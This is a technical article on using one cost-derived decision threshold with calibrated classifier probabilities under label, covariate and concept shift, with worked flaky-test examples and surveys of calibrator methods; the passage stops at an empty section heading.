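# Using one decision threshold on calibrated probabilities when the data change

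## Scores, probabilities, thresholds and changing data

A binary classifier is a statistical model that sorts cases into two classes, positive and negative, such as spam and ordinary mail or malignant and benign tumours. Most classifiers give each case a numerical score instead of a class. The score is higher the more the case resembles the positives in the training data. Operators commonly turn this score into a decision in two steps. First, a function called a post-hoc calibrator maps the score to a probability that the case is positive. The operator fits the calibrator after the classifier has been trained, using labelled cases that were kept out of training. Then the operator acts on the case if its probability is at or above a threshold, and otherwise leaves it alone.

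The threshold follows from the costs of the two possible errors. These costs often hold steady for years, so operators would like to use the same threshold every month and at every site. They can do so if the probabilities stay calibrated, but they may not when the data change.

A real example comes from software testing, where development teams test each change automatically. Some failures are "flaky", meaning that the same test passes when it is run again. The team can rerun a failed test automatically or escalate it to an engineer. *A Practical Framework for Flaky Failure Triage in Distributed Database Continuous Integration* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes this choice using a single cost-derived threshold across time periods, workloads and software versions. The paper's benchmark has 3,680 failed runs, 462 of them flaky. The example below uses the same decision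 with invented numbers.

### A thousand failed runs

Suppose a team reruns 1,000 failed runs and finds that 150 were flaky. Flaky is the positive class. Suppose also that the classifier gives only four different scores, which keeps the arithmetic short.

| Score | Runs | Flaky | Share flaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 500 | 10 | 0.02 |
| 0.40 | 250 | 25 | 0.10 |
| 0.70 | 150 | 45 | 0.30 |
| 0.90 | 100 | 70 | 0.70 |

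The scores lie between 0 and 1, but they are not calibrated probabilities, because only 30 percent of the runs that scored 0.70 were flaky. A probability p is calibrated if a fraction p of the cases given that probability turn out positive. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities*, write this condition as P(Y = + | f(X) = s) = s for every value s that the classifier f can return. The idea comes from weather forecasting and is older than machine learning. Their survey reprints a table of 123 rain forecasts from 1920, in which rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40 and 49 percent, so those forecasts were somewhat too low. A single forecast could not have shown this, because calibration is a property of many predictions taken together.

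For this team, the calibrator can be a lookup table based on the last column of the table above, which maps a score of 0.10 to a probability of 0.02, 0.40 to 0.10, and so on. Suppose that rerunning a persistent failure wastes one unit, and that escalating a flaky one wastes three units of an engineer's time. A rerun then has the lower expected cost whenever the probability of flakiness is above the cost-derived threshold, τ* = 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25.

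If the team skips the calibrator and compares the raw scores with 0.25, it reruns 500 runs, of which 360 were persistent, and sends 10 flaky runs to an engineer, for a total cost of 360 + 3 × 10 = 390. With the calibrator, it reruns only the two upper groups, wastes 135 reruns and misses 35 flaky failures, and the cost falls to 240. The classifier and the threshold are the same in both cases, but the calibrator moves the raw cut-off, the score at which the decision changes, from between 0.10 and 0.40 to between 0.40 and 0.70. A team with no model could escalate everything at a cost of 450 or rerun everything at a cost of 850, so a threshold rule is worth having only if it costs less than both.

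### Ranking well with the wrong numbers

The usual measure of ranking quality is the ROC AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative, with ties counting half. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The example has 150 × 850 = 127,500 positive-negative pairs and an AUC of 0.867. The AUC is the same for the raw scores and the calibrated probabilities because the lookup table changes every number but preserves their order.

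Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) give an extreme example of this in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. Their case study is ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. It had an AUROC of 0.91 on 894 women, and clinicians often use a threshold of 10 percent for choosing the more extensive operation. Dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged. But no woman's probability could then exceed 1 percent, so applying the 10 percent threshold would mean recommending against the more extensive operation for all of them.

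Distorted classifier scores are common. Silva Filho and colleagues describe overconfident classifiers, whose scores are too close to 0 and 1, and underconfident ones, whose scores cluster around the middle. Some models, such as support vector machines, return a distance from a boundary rather than a probability. In each case, the order of the scores may still be useful. Probabilities can also be poor in only part of the data. *Condition-Stratified Robustness Analysis of Post-Hoc Calibration Methods for Probabilistic Classifiers* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a model with an AUROC of 0.85 on a pooled test set but poor probabilities in one subgroup, a problem that an operator who looks only at the pooled figure will miss.

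### Two measures of error in probabilities

Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between predicted and observed frequency. To compute it one sorts the predictions into bins, takes in each bin the absolute difference between the mean prediction and the share of positives, and averages these differences with weights equal to the bins' shares of the cases:

ECE = Σ (cases in bin ÷ all cases) × |share of positives in bin − mean prediction in bin|

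The Brier score doesn't use bins. It is the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a positive and 0 for a negative. For instance, among the runs that scored 0.70, each of the 45 flaky ones contributes (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09 and each of the 105 persistent ones contributes 0.70² = 0.49, so the average for these runs is 0.37. Here are both measures for the raw scores.

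| Score | Share of runs | Gap | Contribution to ECE | Mean squared error | Contribution to Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.040 | 0.026 | 0.0130 |
| 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.075 | 0.180 | 0.0450 |
| 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.060 | 0.370 | 0.0555 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.020 | 0.250 | 0.0250 |
| All | 1.00 | | **0.195** | | **0.1385** |

After calibration the ECE is zero because the team fitted the lookup table to these same runs, so testing the table requires new cases. The Brier score drops to 0.0848. Silva Filho and colleagues split the score into two parts. The calibration loss comes from predictions that differ from the observed frequencies, and was 0.0537 in the example before calibration. The refinement loss comes from giving the same prediction to positives and negatives, and is 0.0848. A calibrator can remove the calibration loss, but reducing the refinement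 loss would need a classifier that separates the classes better.

A model that outputs 0.15 for every run has a Brier score of 0.1275, which is better than that of the raw scores, even though it cannot distinguish between runs. It also has an ECE of zero, so a low ECE alone is weak evidence that a model is useful.

Published values of ECE and the Brier score need careful interpretation. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) defines ECE for the whole population, as the expected value of |E[Y | Z] − Z| with Z the prediction, and treats the binned figure as an estimate of it. Errors in opposite directions can cancel within a bin and so not show up in the estimate. ECE also refers to more than one quantity. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, works through a version that uses only the probability of the most likely class and compares it with the model's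 accuracy. On one toy set of 30 predictions, Silva Filho and colleagues get 0.1873 for a single class and 0.2117 for the most likely class. A threshold on the probability of one class calls for the single-class version, which the table above uses. The original Brier score sums over both classes and runs from 0 to 2. Half that value is now commonly reported, and the figures here use that version.

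### Three kinds of shift

The source is the data on which the operator fitted the calibrator, and the target is the data on which the calibrator is now used. Here x is what the classifier can observe about a case, and y is the case's true class. The names for the ways in which source and target can differ were somewhat inconsistent until *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) proposed a common set, and most later work stays close to it.

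**Label shift**, also called prior probability shift, means that the frequency of positives, P(y), changes while the distribution of cases within each class, P(x | y), stays the same. *Distribution shift* (Wong, 2022) gives the example of models that predict Covid test results. The share of positive tests rises and falls with waves of infection, while the way infection leads to a positive test stays roughly the same.

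**Covariate shift** means that the mix of inputs, P(x), changes while the chance of a positive for a given input, P(y | x), does not. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, from Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of a classifier that is trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then given only cartoons. A cartoon cat is still labelled a cat, but the classifier was not trained on any images like it.

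**Concept shift** means that P(y | x) itself changes. The same chapter gives the example of soft drinks, where the right name for the same drink depends on where in the United States the speaker lives. In medicine, a patchy pattern on a chest X-ray that once counted as bacterial pneumonia might, after 2020, count as Covid pneumonia, according to *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024).

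Label shift also changes P(y | x). In an epidemic, for example, the same cough is more likely to be caused by the disease. Under label shift, the new base rate accounts for the whole change in P(y | x), and we can calculate its size with Bayes' rule. Concept shift is a change in P(y | x) that no change in the base rate can explain.

The failed runs can illustrate a label shift. Suppose the team replaces an overloaded storage system and four fifths of the flaky failures disappear, evenly across the scores, while the persistent failures stay unchanged. The next batch has 880 runs, 30 of them flaky.

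| Old calibrated probability | Runs | Flaky | Share flaky now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 492 | 2 | 0.004 |
| 0.10 | 230 | 5 | 0.02 |
| 0.30 | 114 | 9 | 0.08 |
| 0.70 | 44 | 14 | 0.32 |

The AUC is still 0.867, so the ranking is intact. The ECE of the old probabilities is 0.077, which looks tolerable and is well below the 0.195 of the raw scores in the first batch. But the rule reruns the same two groups as before, wasting 135 reruns and missing 7 flaky failures, at a cost of 156. Escalating everything would have cost 90, so the team would do better to switch the system off. The problem is the old probabilities, not the threshold of 0.25. Applying that threshold to the shares in the last column would rerun only the bottom row, at a cost of 78.

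### Time and place as sources of shift

Practitioners more often speak of "temporal" or "cross-domain" shift. These terms identify where a shift comes from but not which of the three kinds it is. Moreno-Torres and colleagues list changes of time and place among the causes of dataset shift and warn against confusing the causes with the shift itself. Wong likewise calls temporal, environmental and group changes "an orthogonal property".

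The distinction matters because different data change in different ways over time. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) trained models on past data and tested them on later periods. One of their datasets holds 37,921 portraits of American high-school seniors from 1905 to 2013, labelled by the sitter's sex. Hair and clothing changed a great deal over that period, but the balance of the sexes barely changed, and they interpret the models' decline in performance as the result of covariate and concept shift. In another dataset, of scientific abstracts, both the mix of subjects and the vocabulary changed, which produced label and covariate shift.

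Mixtures like these seem to be normal. Holzinger and Colletti hold that the kinds of shift rarely occur in isolation, although in 2012 Moreno-Torres and colleagues set combined shifts aside because they considered them rarer than the pure kinds and impossible to solve. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) describes temporal shift in tabular data as bringing all three kinds at once. An operator who knows only that six months have passed therefore knows little about what happened to the probabilities. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), on language models that grade other models' answers, tests covariate shift and label shift as separate hypotheses. It does not infer that P(y | x) has changed merely because one attempted correction failed.

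### The operator's question

Ordinary calibration theory does not cover this situation. Silva Filho and colleagues limit their survey to classifiers used in the setting where they were calibrated, allowing only for changes in the base rate or the costs.

*Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) shows how badly a carried-over threshold can fail. It tests a probe, a small classifier that reads a video model's internal state and signals when the model has seen enough to answer. The probe's expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.10 and 0.14 on data like its own, but 0.81 on an outside benchmark. The old threshold was clearly useless on that benchmark, where its accuracy was 0.14, against 0.87 for a threshold chosen on the new data. The 0.87 does not prove that the probe still ranked examples well, because a rule that always gives the same answer can score that high if one class is common enough.

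Other teams stop using the probabilities altogether. In *Split the Labor* (2026), one tenth of the cases had about a 2 percent predicted chance of an event within 90 days, but the event occurred in 9 percent of them. A calibrator fitted on the earlier period did not help, which the paper attributes to a change in the base rate. Its system now uses the scores only to rank cases. This is sensible when the job is to work down a list from the top, but it doesn't help someone who must decide about each case as it arrives.

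Fresh labels would settle the matter, but the operator usually lacks them. Dive into Deep Learning treats unlabelled target data as the standard setting and gives an example of a change that such data cannot reveal. If the correct label for every cat became "dog" while the pictures stayed the same, the inputs would show no difference. Where labels do arrive, the operator's own policy may have affected them. In the system of Zhu and colleagues, a failure counts as flaky only if one of a fixed number of reruns passes, so a team with a small rerun budget records some flaky failures as persistent and underestimates the base rate of flaky failures.

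The operator then has an undisputed threshold of 0.25, a calibrator fitted on last year's runs, and a few late labels. If the calibrator gives a new failure a 0.30 probability of being flaky, a rerun is worthwhile only if more than 25% of such failures are still flaky.

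## Deriving the threshold from costs

The threshold of 0.25 for the failed runs came from comparing two expected costs. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) describes the general method. An action's expected cost is the sum of its costs in each class, weighted by the probability of that class, and the best action is the one with the lower expected cost. That action may be to treat a case as positive even when it is probably negative. For example, a bank can be right to decline a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

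### Comparing two expected costs

Let p be the calibrated probability that a case is positive. Acting on a negative case costs c_fp, the cost of a false positive. Leaving a positive case alone costs c_fn, the cost of a false negative. If correct decisions cost nothing, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_fp and not acting has an expected cost of p × c_fn. Acting is at least as cheap when

(1 − p) × c_fp ≤ p × c_fn, which rearranges to p ≥ c_fp / (c_fp + c_fn) = τ*

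As p rises, the expected cost of acting falls and the expected cost of not acting grows, so the two are equal at exactly one value of p. Acting only when p is above that value gives the lower expected cost in each case, and so the lowest total over any set of cases. The frequency of positives affects the decision only through p, so it does not appear in the formula for the threshold.

Correct decisions often have costs too. In that case, c_fp is the extra cost of acting on a negative rather than leaving it alone, and c_fn is the extra cost of leaving a positive alone rather than acting on it. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, derive a threshold this way for ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model. They measure each cost as the percentage of women who die or suffer severe illness: 95 for a missed cancer, 15 for a cancer found and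 treated, 5 for an unnecessary operation and 0 for a benign tumour left alone. Intervening adds 5 when the tumour is benign and saves 80 when it is malignant, so the threshold is 5/(5 + 80), or about 6 percent.

Both differences have to be positive. If acting on a negative costs no more than leaving it alone, the best policy is to act on every case, and the operator doesn't need a model. Elkan also insists on measuring all costs from the same baseline, and criticises the cost table published with a well-known set of German loan data. The table assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer, 5 to approving a bad one and 0 otherwise, although a refusal leaves the bank with the same money whether the customer is good or bad. The mistake leaves the threshold at 1/6 because it adds the same amount to the cost of both actions for good customers. But it makes total costs misleading when the share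 of good customers changes.

### A cost for the action itself

An automatic rerun uses machine time whether or not the test passes. Zhu and colleagues call this overhead c_auto and count it separately from c_fp, the cost of rerunning a failure that turns out to be persistent. The expected cost of a rerun is then c_auto + (1 − p) × c_fp, while escalating still costs p × c_fn, so

τ* = (c_auto + c_fp) / (c_fp + c_fn)

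With costs of 0.15 for the overhead, 1 for a false positive and 8 for a false negative, the threshold is (0.15 + 1)/(1 + 8) ≈ 0.128. Raising the overhead or the cost of a false positive raises the threshold, while raising the cost of a false negative lowers it.

| Change | c_auto | c_fp | c_fn | τ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 1 | 8 | 0.128 |
| c_fn halved | 0.15 | 1 | 4 | 0.230 |
| c_fn doubled | 0.15 | 1 | 16 | 0.068 |
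| c_auto doubled | 0.30 | 1 | 8 | 0.144 |

The cost of a missed flaky failure, c_fn, is far larger than the overhead here. If the overhead were larger than c_fn, the threshold would exceed 1 and no rerun would be worthwhile.

The operator must not count the overhead in both c_auto and c_fp. *Cost-Aware Prediction (CAP)* (2025), a paper on predicting death from heart failure, avoids this by defining a treatment cost that is the same whether the prediction is right or wrong, and an error cost that covers only the additional harm of a mistake.

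### Accepting an answer or sending it to a person

The same comparison applies to typed decision models, which return a probability for each option the caller supplies and generate no text. Software can accept the most probable option or send the case to a person. *Marimba* (2026), which describes a model of this kind for speech, sets no threshold for automated action and leaves the choice to the application's developers, who know the costs of its errors.

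Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, give the rule. Let C be the calibrated probability that the model's answer is right, C_e the cost of a wrong automatic action and C_r the smaller cost of a review. Accepting has an expected cost of (1 − C) × C_e and escalating costs C_r, so the software should accept when

C > 1 − C_r / C_e

This is the earlier formula with "the answer is wrong" as the positive class and escalation as the action. The review cost replaces c_auto, and c_fp is zero because reviewing a right answer costs no more than reviewing a wrong one.

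If an error costs four times as much as a review, the threshold is 0.75. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) show in *Act or Escalate?* that if a model consistently overstates its chance of being right by 10 points, answers with only a 65 percent chance of being right will pass this threshold. They also tested whether language models could weigh the costs themselves. Qwen3.5-9B made the choice with the lower expected cost in 62.0 percent of cases, in 63.9 percent when the prompt stated the cost ratio, and in 78.8 percent when it could also reason at length. Fine-tuning it to write out the expected-cost calculation removed all but one error, which suggests that ordinary code should do this comparison wherever a calibrated probability is available.

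The rule assumes that the reviewer is always right. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) adds the expected cost of the reviewer's mistakes to the cost of escalating. If the reviewer errs in 5 percent of cases, the threshold falls from 0.75 to 0.70. The rule also assumes that all wrong answers cost the same. If they don't, the threshold has to depend on which answer the model gave.

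*Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) derives two thresholds for this case. In its heart failure example, patients with a probability below 0.05 get an automatic negative decision, those at 0.80 or higher get an automatic positive one, and everyone in between goes to manual review. Costs of 1 for a review, 5 for a false positive and 20 for a false negative would produce these thresholds. If a review cost 4 instead, both thresholds would be 0.20 and nobody would go to review.

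### What one threshold for every domain presupposes

*On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning* (Verma, Fischer and Nalisnick, 2024) points out that perfect calibration allows a health facility to use the same risk threshold for everyone when it recommends expensive further tests. But this also requires that the costs are the same for everyone, that the facility has no quota of tests, and that it can decide each case independently.

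Costs often differ between domains. Since 2015 the guideline for England and Wales has used a 3 percent risk of cancer as the threshold for most urgent referrals. Nicholson, Funston and colleagues (2025), in *Is now the time to rethink risk thresholds in cancer referral guidelines?*, argue that one figure for all cancers may be wrong because the investigations differ so much. A chest X-ray is cheap and does little harm, which could justify a lower threshold than for an endoscopy. A single disease may also need several thresholds. Bench (2026), in *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences*, studies wearable devices that screen for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause a stroke. In the paper's simplified cost model, the threshold is 0.381 if a missed case carries a 2.5 percent risk of stroke within a year, 0.293 if the risk is 3.7 percent and 0.218 if it is 5.5 percent.

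Costs can even change from case to case, and the threshold then has to change with them. In Elkan's card example, refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank $20 and refusing a legitimate one loses it $20. Approving a fraudulent payment of x dollars loses x, and approving a legitimate one earns 2 percent of x. The bank should refuse when the probability of fraud is at least (20 + 0.02x)/(40 + 1.02x), which is 0.40 for a $10 payment, 0.15 for $100 and 0.04 for $1,000.

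A quota changes the rule even when costs are constant. Acting on a case with probability p saves an expected p × c_fn − c_auto − (1 − p) × c_fp, which equals (c_fp + c_fn) × (p − τ*). Without a quota, the operator acts whenever this saving is positive. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* shows that when only k actions are allowed, the lowest-cost policy acts on the k cases with the largest expected savings, or on fewer if fewer than k have positive savings.

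In the first batch of 1,000 failed runs, a threshold of 0.25 led to 250 reruns and a cost of 240. If the team has capacity for only 100 reruns, it should choose the 100 runs with a probability of 0.70, and the cost rises to 270. Runs with a probability of 0.30 are still worth rerunning, but they exceed the team's capacity. After the storage fix, only 44 runs had a probability above 0.25. If the team still reran 100, the 56 extra runs would each have a probability of about 0.08, and rerunning them would add roughly 38 to the cost.

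When costs are the same for every case, the k cases with the highest probabilities also have the largest expected savings, so a good ranking by probability is enough to choose among the worthwhile cases. That ranking is not enough when costs vary, because a case with a lower probability can save more. In the card example, refusing a $1,000 payment with a 10 percent probability of fraud saves an expected $66, while refusing a $10 payment with a 50 percent probability saves about $5.

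Hospitals face quotas of this kind. Singh, Shah and Vickers, in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, calculate the value of a prediction model when resources are limited. In one of their cases, the hospital can convert surgical beds to intensive care for patients at very high risk. Singh and colleagues find that converting beds recovers some of the benefit lost to the shortage, but with a higher penalty for false positives. The threshold for using a converted bed should therefore be higher than for an ordinary intensive care bed.

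Cases can also affect each other even without a fixed quota. *Progress in sepsis prediction models* describes alarm fatigue, in which clinicians who receive too many false alarms lose trust in the alarms and respond less. Each false alarm reduces the value of the true ones, so c_fp depends on how many alarms the system has already raised. Comparing expected costs one case at a time misses this effect, so the hospital has to compare the total costs of whole alarm policies.

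Finally, the threshold formula assumes that the operator must choose between the two actions now. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) considers build failures for which a team can first pay for another run and use its result as evidence. Marking a failure as intermittent wastes two hours of a developer's time if it is a real regression, and the alternative takes fifteen minutes, so the threshold is a regression probability of 15/120 = 0.125. This threshold applies only to the final choice, and before that the system weighs the price of more evidence against its likely effect on the decision. On real outcomes, this policy was not clearly better than rerunning once and then escalating. The 95 percent interval for the difference in cost ran from $1.32 less to $3.22 more per failure.

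### Thresholds tuned on validation data

Many developers choose a threshold without stating any costs. They try a range of values on labelled validation data and keep the one that scores best on some measure. A common measure is F1, which equals 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. Another is balanced accuracy, the average of the classifier's accuracy on positives and its accuracy on negatives. Others look for a threshold that meets a promised accuracy among the cases the system acts on.

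The thresholds that maximize F1 and balanced accuracy depend on the make-up of the validation data. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves that with calibrated probabilities, the best threshold for F1 is half the highest F1 the classifier can reach. That maximum changes with the class mix. For balanced accuracy, the best threshold is the share of positives, π. Acting on a case with probability p raises the true positive rate in proportion to p/π and lowers the true negative rate in proportion to (1 − p)/(1 − π), so the gain outweighs the loss when p is above π.

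The table applies these rules to the two batches of failed runs, using probabilities that are exactly right in both.

| Aim | Threshold in the first batch (15% flaky) | Threshold after the storage fix (3.4% flaky) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest cost, with costs of 1 and 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Highest F1 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Highest balanced accuracy | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| At least 45% of reruns pass | 0.30 | none |

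A team that retunes for balanced accuracy after the fix would rerun 158 runs at a cost of 156, twice the cost of 78 with a threshold of 0.25. Of the runs with a probability of at least 0.30, 46 percent were flaky in the first batch, but only 32 percent are after the fix. A team that keeps 0.30 as its threshold therefore breaks its promise, even though every probability is right.

A promise about the share of reruns that will pass concerns the average of all the cases above the threshold, while the cost rule concerns the case exactly at it. The two are easy to confuse because promising that a quarter of reruns will pass sounds like setting a threshold of 0.25. In the first batch, however, the team could keep that promise while rerunning everything with a probability of 0.10 or more, at a cost of 390 instead of 240. The same difference appears in medical testing. Nicholson and colleagues note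 that 9 percent of women at or above the usual cut-off for CA125, a blood test for ovarian cancer, have the disease, but a woman exactly at the cut-off has a risk of only 1 percent.

F1 has a further weakness when software decides whether to accept a model's answers. Brom and Weigang note that it gives no credit for escalating wrong answers and weighs the two kinds of error almost equally, so maximising it leads the software to accept nearly everything. *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025) criticises F1 because its best raw cut-off moves towards the top of the scale as positives become rare, and proposes a measure whose cut-off does not move. But with fixed error costs, the raw cut-off should rise as positives become rarer, because the same score then corresponds to a lower probability. The problem is that F1 moves it by an amount unrelated to the costs.

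Choosing the threshold with the fewest errors assumes that both kinds of error have the same cost. On the ADNEX data, Wynants and colleagues find that this threshold is 31 percent, while the threshold derived from their cost estimates is 6 percent. The 6 percent threshold detects 98 percent of cancers, and the 31 percent threshold detects 88 percent. By those estimates, errors would lead to about 1.8 additional deaths or severe illnesses per 100 women at the 6 percent threshold and about 4.4 at the 31 percent threshold. They add that a threshold tuned to the data varies from sample to sample, especially in small datasets.

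Some thresholds are tuned for counting rather than for deciding how to act. *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (2026) includes a rule that makes a classifier apply each label as often as human annotators did in the validation data. False and missed labels then cancel out in the total, but only for a similar mix of texts. The rule also does not account for which error is worse.

Tuning also makes sense when the probabilities are poor but the ranking is sound. The developer can then search the validation data for the raw cut-off with the lowest cost. Elkan recommends this for naive Bayes classifiers, whose probabilities tend to be too extreme. According to Silva Filho and colleagues, though, the developer has to repeat the search whenever the costs or the class mix change, whereas one calibrator serves every cost ratio.

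### When the costs are uncertain

Reliable cost figures are rare, and they may not hold at another time or place. Wynants and colleagues suggest asking people for the smallest and largest number of false positives they would tolerate to find one true positive. An answer of N corresponds to a threshold of 1/(1 + N), so tolerating 16 unnecessary operations per detected cancer gives a threshold of 6 percent, and tolerating 99 gives 1 percent. For severe illnesses, the upper end of the threshold range rarely exceeds 50 percent.

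An operator who is unsure of the costs but must pick one threshold now, and wants the lowest average cost, can put the average of each cost into the formula instead of a range, because expected cost is linear in the costs. Suppose c_fn is equally likely to be 4 or 16, with the other costs at 1 and 0.15. The average c_fn is 10, so the threshold is 1.15/11 = 0.105. Averaging the two separate thresholds, 0.230 and 0.068, would give 0.149, which is too high.

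A range of thresholds is needed when users or sites have different costs, or when a developer must choose a model before anyone has settled the costs. For these cases, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, average the excess cost of a model's decisions over only the plausible thresholds, such as 5 to 20 percent. The ordinary Brier score averages over every threshold from 0 to 1, including many that no user would choose.

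The range is clearest when stated first as a cost ratio and then converted to thresholds. A team might estimate that missing a flaky failure costs two to six times as much as a wasted rerun, which puts the threshold between 0.14 and 0.33. It can then count the runs whose probabilities fall inside that range. In the first batch, these are the 150 runs with a probability of 0.30, and the other 850 get the same action at either threshold. Rerunning the 150 wastes 105 reruns. Escalating them misses 45 flaky failures, which costs as much as 90 wasted reruns at the low ratio and 270 at the high one. Rerunning them therefore costs at most 15 wasted reruns more than escalating them, while escalating them could cost up to 165 more than rerunning them.

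## Fitting the calibrator on the original data

An operator fits the calibrator on held-out labelled cases, called the calibration set. The lookup table for the 1,000 failed runs was the simplest kind of calibrator, and it worked because the classifier gave only four different scores. Most classifiers give almost every case a different score, so a lookup table would have one case in each row, with a share of 0 or 1. Kull, Silva Filho and Flach (2017) point out in *Beyond sigmoids* that such a table would do badly on new cases. Every practical calibrator therefore assumes something about the shape of the map from score to probability.

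### Smooth calibrators

**Sigmoid scaling**, or Platt scaling, passes the score s through an S-shaped curve with two parameters:

g(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × s + c)))

The slope a makes the curve steeper or flatter, and the intercept c moves it sideways. John Platt devised the method for support vector machines. Fitting the curve means choosing the a and c that minimise the log loss on the calibration set, which amounts to a logistic regression with the score as its only input. Each positive case adds −ln p to the loss and each negative case adds −ln(1 − p), so a prediction of 0.5 always adds 0.69, while a confident wrong prediction adds far more. Lin, Lin and Weng prove in *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines* that the problem is convex, so an optimiser cannot get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum.

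Platt also softened the labels to stop the curve from becoming too steep on small samples. With N₊ positives and N₋ negatives, the target is (N₊ + 1)/(N₊ + 2) instead of 1 for positives, and 1/(N₋ + 2) instead of 0 for negatives. The target for positives is 0.917 with ten positives and 0.998 with 462, so the adjustment matters only in small sets.

Kull and colleagues show that the sigmoid is exactly right when the scores within each class follow a normal distribution and both distributions have the same variance. The slope is then the distance between the two class means divided by that variance. Other distributions also work if their ratio has the same form. But scores between 0 and 1 often don't fit this assumption, and no sigmoid leaves them unchanged, so the method can make good probabilities worse. On one dataset of satellite images, it raised the log loss of a boosted classifier from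 0.041 to 0.053. An operator can avoid this problem by giving the sigmoid the log-odds z = ln(s/(1 − s)) instead of the score s. A slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 then return the original score.

**Temperature scaling** also works on the log-odds, but has a single parameter, the temperature T:

g(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z/T))

A temperature above 1 pulls probabilities towards 0.5, and one below 1 pushes them towards 0 or 1. The fit again minimises the log loss. The method assumes that the classifier's log-odds are wrong only by a common factor, and therefore that a score of 0.5 is already correct.

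*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) made temperature scaling popular. For one network that sorts images into 100 classes, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 16.5 to 1.3 percent, while isotonic regression, described below, reached 5.0 percent. These figures cover only the probability of the most likely class. The paper also assumes that the training, validation and test data all come from the same distribution. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that the fit is convex and has a single solution if the classifier gets at least one calibration case wrong. If it gets none wrong, which can easily happen by chance in a small calibration set, the fit drives the temperature towards zero and every prediction towards certainty. One of their remedies is to forbid temperatures below 1.

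**Beta calibration** has three parameters:

g(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × ln s − b × ln(1 − s) + c)))

Beta calibration assumes that the ratio of the two classes' score distributions has the same form as the ratio of two beta distributions, a flexible family on the range from 0 to 1. The parameters a and b must not be negative, or the curve could fall as the score rises. *Beta calibration* (2017), a shorter first paper by the same three authors, shows that the fit is an ordinary logistic regression with two inputs, ln s and −ln(1 − s). If either input's coefficient is negative, the operator can set it to zero and refit the others.

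The other two maps are special cases of beta calibration. *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) notes that setting a = b gives the sigmoid on log-odds, and that setting c = 0 as well gives temperature scaling with T = 1/a. Kull and colleagues give the example of a naive Bayes classifier that receives k copies of one well-calibrated feature. Because it counts the feature k times, it raises the odds to the power k. Beta calibration with a = b = 1/k and c = 0 corrects this exactly, as does temperature scaling with T = k. The extra parameters are useful when the distortion differs between low and high scores, or when all the scores are too high.

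The type of distortion depends on the classifier. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005), in *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning*, found that neural networks, unlike naive Bayes, were well calibrated without correction. By 2017, neural networks were no longer well calibrated. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* reports an ECE between 4 and 10 percent for most of the networks tested, and finds that calibration got worse as networks became deeper and wider.

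### Isotonic regression and other step functions

**Isotonic regression** assumes only that the probability never falls as the score rises. Among all maps with this property, it picks the one with the lowest Brier score on the calibration set. It has no fixed number of parameters, because the data determine how many steps the map has.

The usual algorithm sorts the cases by score and merges neighbouring groups whenever the higher-scoring group has the lower share of positives. Suppose that 7 of 50 calibration cases scoring about 0.45 are positive, a share of 0.14, but only 5 of 50 scoring about 0.55 are, a share of 0.10. The algorithm pools the two groups into one flat step with a probability of 12/100 = 0.12. It keeps merging until no such pairs remain. If none of the lowest-scoring cases are positive, the first step gets a probability of exactly 0, and if all of the highest-scoring cases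 are positive, the last step gets exactly 1. Silva Filho and colleagues mention that these are commonly replaced with values slightly above 0 or below 1.

**Histogram binning** fixes the bin boundaries in advance and assigns each bin its observed share of positives. It can fit a relationship of any shape, even one where the share of positives falls as the score rises, but it gives every case in a bin the same probability, and the operator has to choose the number of bins. **Bayesian binning** averages over many possible sets of boundaries.

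**Venn-Abers prediction** runs isotonic regression twice for each new case, adding the case to the calibration set once as a negative and once as a positive. This gives two probabilities, which are further apart where labels are scarce. For a new case that scores 0.50 in the example above, they are 12/101 = 0.119 and 13/101 = 0.129. These fall on opposite sides of a 0.128 threshold, so a single label can change the decision. A common formula for merging the pair, p₁/(1 − p₀ + p₁), gives 0.127.

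### One threshold is one raw cut-off

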